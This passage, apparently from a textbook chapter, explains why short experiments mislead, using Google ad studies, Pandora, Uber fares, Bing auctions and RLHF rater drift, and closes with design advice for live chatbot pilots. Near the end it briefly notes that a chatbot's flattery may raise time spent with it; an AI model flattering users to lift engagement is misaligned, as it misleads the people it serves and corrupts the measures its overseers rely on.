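- During the test, a fresh random sample of people from a pool that normally sees the old version gets the new version each day. Comparing them with people who have had the new version throughout shows how much the long-term group has learned so far.

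Google identified people by cookies, small files that recognize a returning browser, so it called the second method a cookie-day experiment. In ten such studies of changes to the number and ranking of ads, people's willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level. The path was close to

change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−kt)),

with the same learning rate k for all ten.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change adds 10% more ads and eventually reduces clicks per ad by 12%, with half the reduction occurring in the first 30 days. After two weeks, clicks per ad would be only 3.3% lower, so total clicks would be up about 6%. In the long run, they would be 3% below their original level.

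A typical study lasted about three months. The results led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business. Hohnhold and O'Brien found in *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) that people became more or less willing to click depending on the quality of the ads they had seen or clicked before. A model based on ad quality could therefore predict the long-term response to many changes from short-term measurements, but the response to changes in the page's design was much harder to predict.

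*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found a different pattern at the music service Pandora. The experiment kept nearly 35 million listeners in fixed groups for 21 months, with more than twice as many ads in the highest group as in the lowest. Listeners were three times as sensitive to ads as a month-long test would have suggested. More ads also increased paid subscriptions, whereas ordinary data from outside the experiment suggested they would reduce them.

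But a developer can't assume that a short pilot understates the final effect. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, found a long-term effect much smaller than the short-term one. Early reactions can also fade because they were partly confusion. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a test on msn.com in which a button that used to open Outlook.com began to open a mail app. The button received extra clicks at first, probably because people kept expecting it to work as before. The difference then shrank rapidly from day to day, and the researchers stopped the test early.

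Both of Google's comparisons could work for a chatbot. After two groups had used different models for three months, the developer could give both groups the old model for two weeks and compare their prompts and ratings. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, the developer would have to turn that memory off or account for it, since its effects could be mistaken for habits the users had learned.

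### Uber fares and drivers' earnings

Uber drivers also adapted to fare changes over several weeks. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, 2023) followed 36 US cities for 138 weeks, from June 2014 to January 2017. Uber changed its base fares several times in every city, often in different weeks or by different amounts, so the researchers could compare cities before and after each change.

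After a 10% fare increase, drivers' hourly earnings rose by about 6% in the first week. By the eighth week the gain was only about 1%. Drivers had responded to the higher pay by working more hours, while passengers wanted fewer rides, so drivers spent more of their time waiting. Over the whole period, a 10% increase had these average effects:

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Share of working time spent with passengers | −7% |
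| Average surge multiplier (the extra charge at busy times) | −2% |
| Passengers' waiting time | −6% |
| Total hours of rides | −2.5% |
| Drivers' hourly earnings | +0.7%, not clearly different from zero |

The figures are consistent, since 1.10 × 0.93 × 0.98 is almost exactly 1. A one-week test would have shown a large benefit to drivers, but that benefit had mostly disappeared two months later.

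Press reports suggest that Uber's own forecasts ignored this adjustment. Leaked spreadsheets used past figures to calculate how many more trips a driver would need after a fare cut to earn as much as before. They were in effect backtests, because they did not account for changes in drivers' hours or passengers' demand.

Uber chose the fares, so this was not a randomized experiment. Hall and colleagues found no sign that earnings were changing before the fares did, and controlling for local economic conditions and competitors made little difference. Two of the three researchers were Uber employees and shareholders.

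### When everyone gets the new model

Even a long pilot can mislead if it includes only a small share of users and their results depend on what everyone else is doing. *Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) gives the example of a college subsidy. Subsidizing a few students raises their enrollment without changing graduates' wages, but subsidizing every student may produce so many graduates that wages fall, which makes college less attractive. The paper cites an analysis in which ignoring this effect made estimates wrong by a factor of about ten.

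The same thing happens with drivers' pay. Suppose customers want a fixed number of hours of rides, and drivers work in proportion to their expected hourly earnings. If 1% of drivers get a 10% higher rate, those drivers will work about 10% more, and the market will hardly change. If all drivers get the higher rate, they will compete for the same customers, and the share of their time spent with passengers will fall by 4.7%. Their expected hourly earnings will therefore rise by only 4.9%, and so will their total working hours.

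Wager and Xu estimate the full response without making a large change for everyone:

1. Offer each driver a rate slightly above or slightly below the usual one, at random. The differences cancel out across drivers, so the market stays almost the same.
2. Compare the two groups to see how strongly drivers respond when only their own rate changes. In the example, a 1% higher rate leads to 1% more work, an individual response of 1.
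3. Use a formula for how drivers' share of time with passengers depends on total supply and demand to convert the individual response into a full response. With fixed demand, an individual response of e becomes e / (1 + e), which is one half in the example.
4. Adjust everyone's rate by a small step in the better direction, and repeat.

Changing everyone's rate from one day to the next would be less informative, because rain could affect demand more than the change in pay did. The method assumes that the market is large, drivers affect one another only through the total supply, and they can anticipate how busy they will be. The company also has to know how supply and demand determine the number of rides each driver gets.

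*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes a related problem with ads on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Users were easy to split into two groups, but several advertisers compete in each auction, so a change for one affects the others. Bottou and colleagues thought a controlled experiment on users and advertisers at once was probably impossible.

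They proposed to estimate how advertisers would respond to a small change. Bing ranked ads by the advertiser's bid times the estimated probability of a click. Multiplying the estimated probability by a small random factor therefore affects an ad's rank as if the bid had changed, and shows how many more clicks a higher bid would bring and what they would cost. If a slightly higher bid would bring 10 extra clicks for $20 and the advertiser has already chosen its best bid, a click must be worth about $2 to it. With such values for all active advertisers, the publisher can calculate how their bids would move after a small change to the ranking rule. The total effect is

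total effect = direct effect + Σ (change in each bid × effect of that bid).

A backtest with fixed bids gives only the direct effect. The rest of the calculation assumes that advertisers already have bids they can't improve with small changes, and that the system has time to settle after each change. It gives little information about advertisers whose ads rarely appear or who bid extremely high, and it doesn't apply to large changes.

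Some of these conditions hold for a chatbot. It may have millions of users, and a developer can give random groups slightly different models, such as two trained with different rubric weights, to see how individual users respond to small changes. But users don't place bids, so the developer can't use bids to calculate what an answer is worth to them. Users also don't affect one another through a single quantity, like the supply of drivers. They may share prompts online, learn from colleagues or compete for the same jobs. A better cover letter might help an applicant in a small pilot but lose its advantage once every applicant has one.

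Training on user feedback creates another such effect. When the pilot includes 1% of users, most ratings still come from users of the old model. After a full launch, ratings come from users of the new model, so the next reward model is trained on different data (a change in the distribution map's output).

When users mainly affect people near them, a developer can assign whole schools, companies or countries to one model. This captures the effects within each group but greatly reduces the sample size. As Wager and Xu point out, a company with 200 million customers in 100 countries has at most 100 units if it assigns by country. Assigning individuals should work well enough for a private question about a medicine, since one patient's answer hardly affects another patient.

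### How raters change their labels

Raters' labels can change with the instructions, pay and examples they receive, even when their values don't. Written guidelines are meant to change labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes the InstructGPT researchers as saying that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, because they wrote the labeling instructions and answered raters' questions. The researchers also favored raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time.

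Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested how far instructions can change preferences. People compared short clips from a driving game with the same scoring throughout: each move lost one point, a coin earned one point and reaching the goal earned 50. They could favor the clip with more points or the one with better decisions, even if it had not yet reached the goal. Training people to use one of these standards brought their labels close to it. Changing only the wording of the question had an effect for some standards and settings but not others.

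The task was much simpler than judging a chatbot's answers. In a follow-up, people trained on one game and tested on another did not follow one of the standards, perhaps because they were tired. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments by Treiman and co-authors in which people changed their answers when they believed those answers would train an AI system.

Pay gives raters another reason to adapt. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) analyzes a contract with a base salary and a bonus for passing a quality test, based on questions with known answers. Suppose the bonus is $10 and a rater would want at least $4 for the extra effort of working carefully. A careful rater passes 95% of the time, and one who always picks the longer answer passes 40% of the time. Careful work then adds $5.50 in expected pay, more than enough to justify the effort.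 If new guidelines favor thorough answers, the longer answer may be correct more often, and a rater who always picks it might pass 70% of the time. Careful work would then add only $2.50, and a rater who weighed only pay against effort would pick the longer answer every time.

Larger bonuses may not solve this. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a study of pay in crowdsourcing experiments, warns that they don't necessarily improve the work and that a badly chosen performance measure can bias behavior. Ordinary users who rate answers are harder to manage because, as *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes, a company can't give anonymous users contracts or performance tests. Some people may also misreport their preferences to influence the model. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a finding that the way standard RLHF combines preferences can reward misreporting.

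Raters' standards can also change as they see more outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) observed nine practitioners writing criteria for a model that extracted names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this only of most items. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that experts and lay users also revised their criteria after seeing outputs, often by adding ones about formatting and readability. It does not establish whether they had learned what mattered or were reacting to those particular outputs.

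Rater drift can change the reward even if the answers stay the same. If raters prefer B to A 80% of the time, the standard formula for reward models scores B 1.39 points higher than A. If they get used to seeing side effects and start preferring B 90% of the time, the gap grows to 2.20 points. With a beta of 1, this would more than double the ratio of Bs to As in the fully optimized policy.

Labels can be unreliable even when the reward hasn't changed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. In experiments reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), people failed to notice when researchers had swapped their recorded preferences, and reward models trained on unstable labels looked normal on standard measures.

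There is little direct evidence on how raters adapt to a new reward. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes bias from working conditions only as "plausible and testable," and none of these studies followed a chatbot's raters from one reward to the next. A developer could test for adaptation by mixing some old pairs of answers into each new batch. If raters now judge the old pairs differently, their standards have changed. To find out why, the developer could randomly give some raters the new guidelines and, separately, show some of them mostly new outputs.

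### What a live pilot needs

A live pilot has to last long enough for people to adapt. Uber's drivers took about two months to adapt and Google's studies took about three, while a month was too short at Pandora. Nobody has established how long chatbot pilots need. The developer can estimate this with Google's cookie-day comparison, continuing until the difference between the groups stops growing. Testing more than one model trained on the new reward also helps, as in a training pilot.

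Some users need to stay on the old model throughout the pilot. At Pandora, 10% of listeners kept the usual number of ads, and the experiment assigned new listeners to groups the same way as existing ones. A small group can stay on the old model even after launch. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes a similar "holdout" group at Facebook, which receives none of the company's experimental changes so that Facebook can measure the combined long-term effect of those changes.

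As in a training pilot, the main outcomes should not be part of the reward. If the reward includes thumbs ratings, the developer could ask users a week later whether the advice was correct, and have experts do a blind review of randomly chosen conversations. Time spent with the chatbot is a poor substitute for these measures because flattery may increase it.

Detecting changes in rare harms requires large samples. If the rate of one kind of harmful answer rose from 1.0 to 1.5 per 1,000 conversations, each group would need about 40,000 conversations before the difference reached twice its standard error. Experts can't grade that many, so the developer would need an automated first check, tested against expert judgments on new outputs.

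Finally, the developer needs a way to return to the old model, written limits that trigger the return, and a named person who can order it. OpenAI could reverse its update in about a day because the earlier version was still available. But restoring a model doesn't immediately restore users' habits or raters' standards, and the pilot's ratings remain in the company's data. The developer should therefore record which model and guidelines were used for each rating, so that it can exclude the pilot's ratings when training the next reward model.
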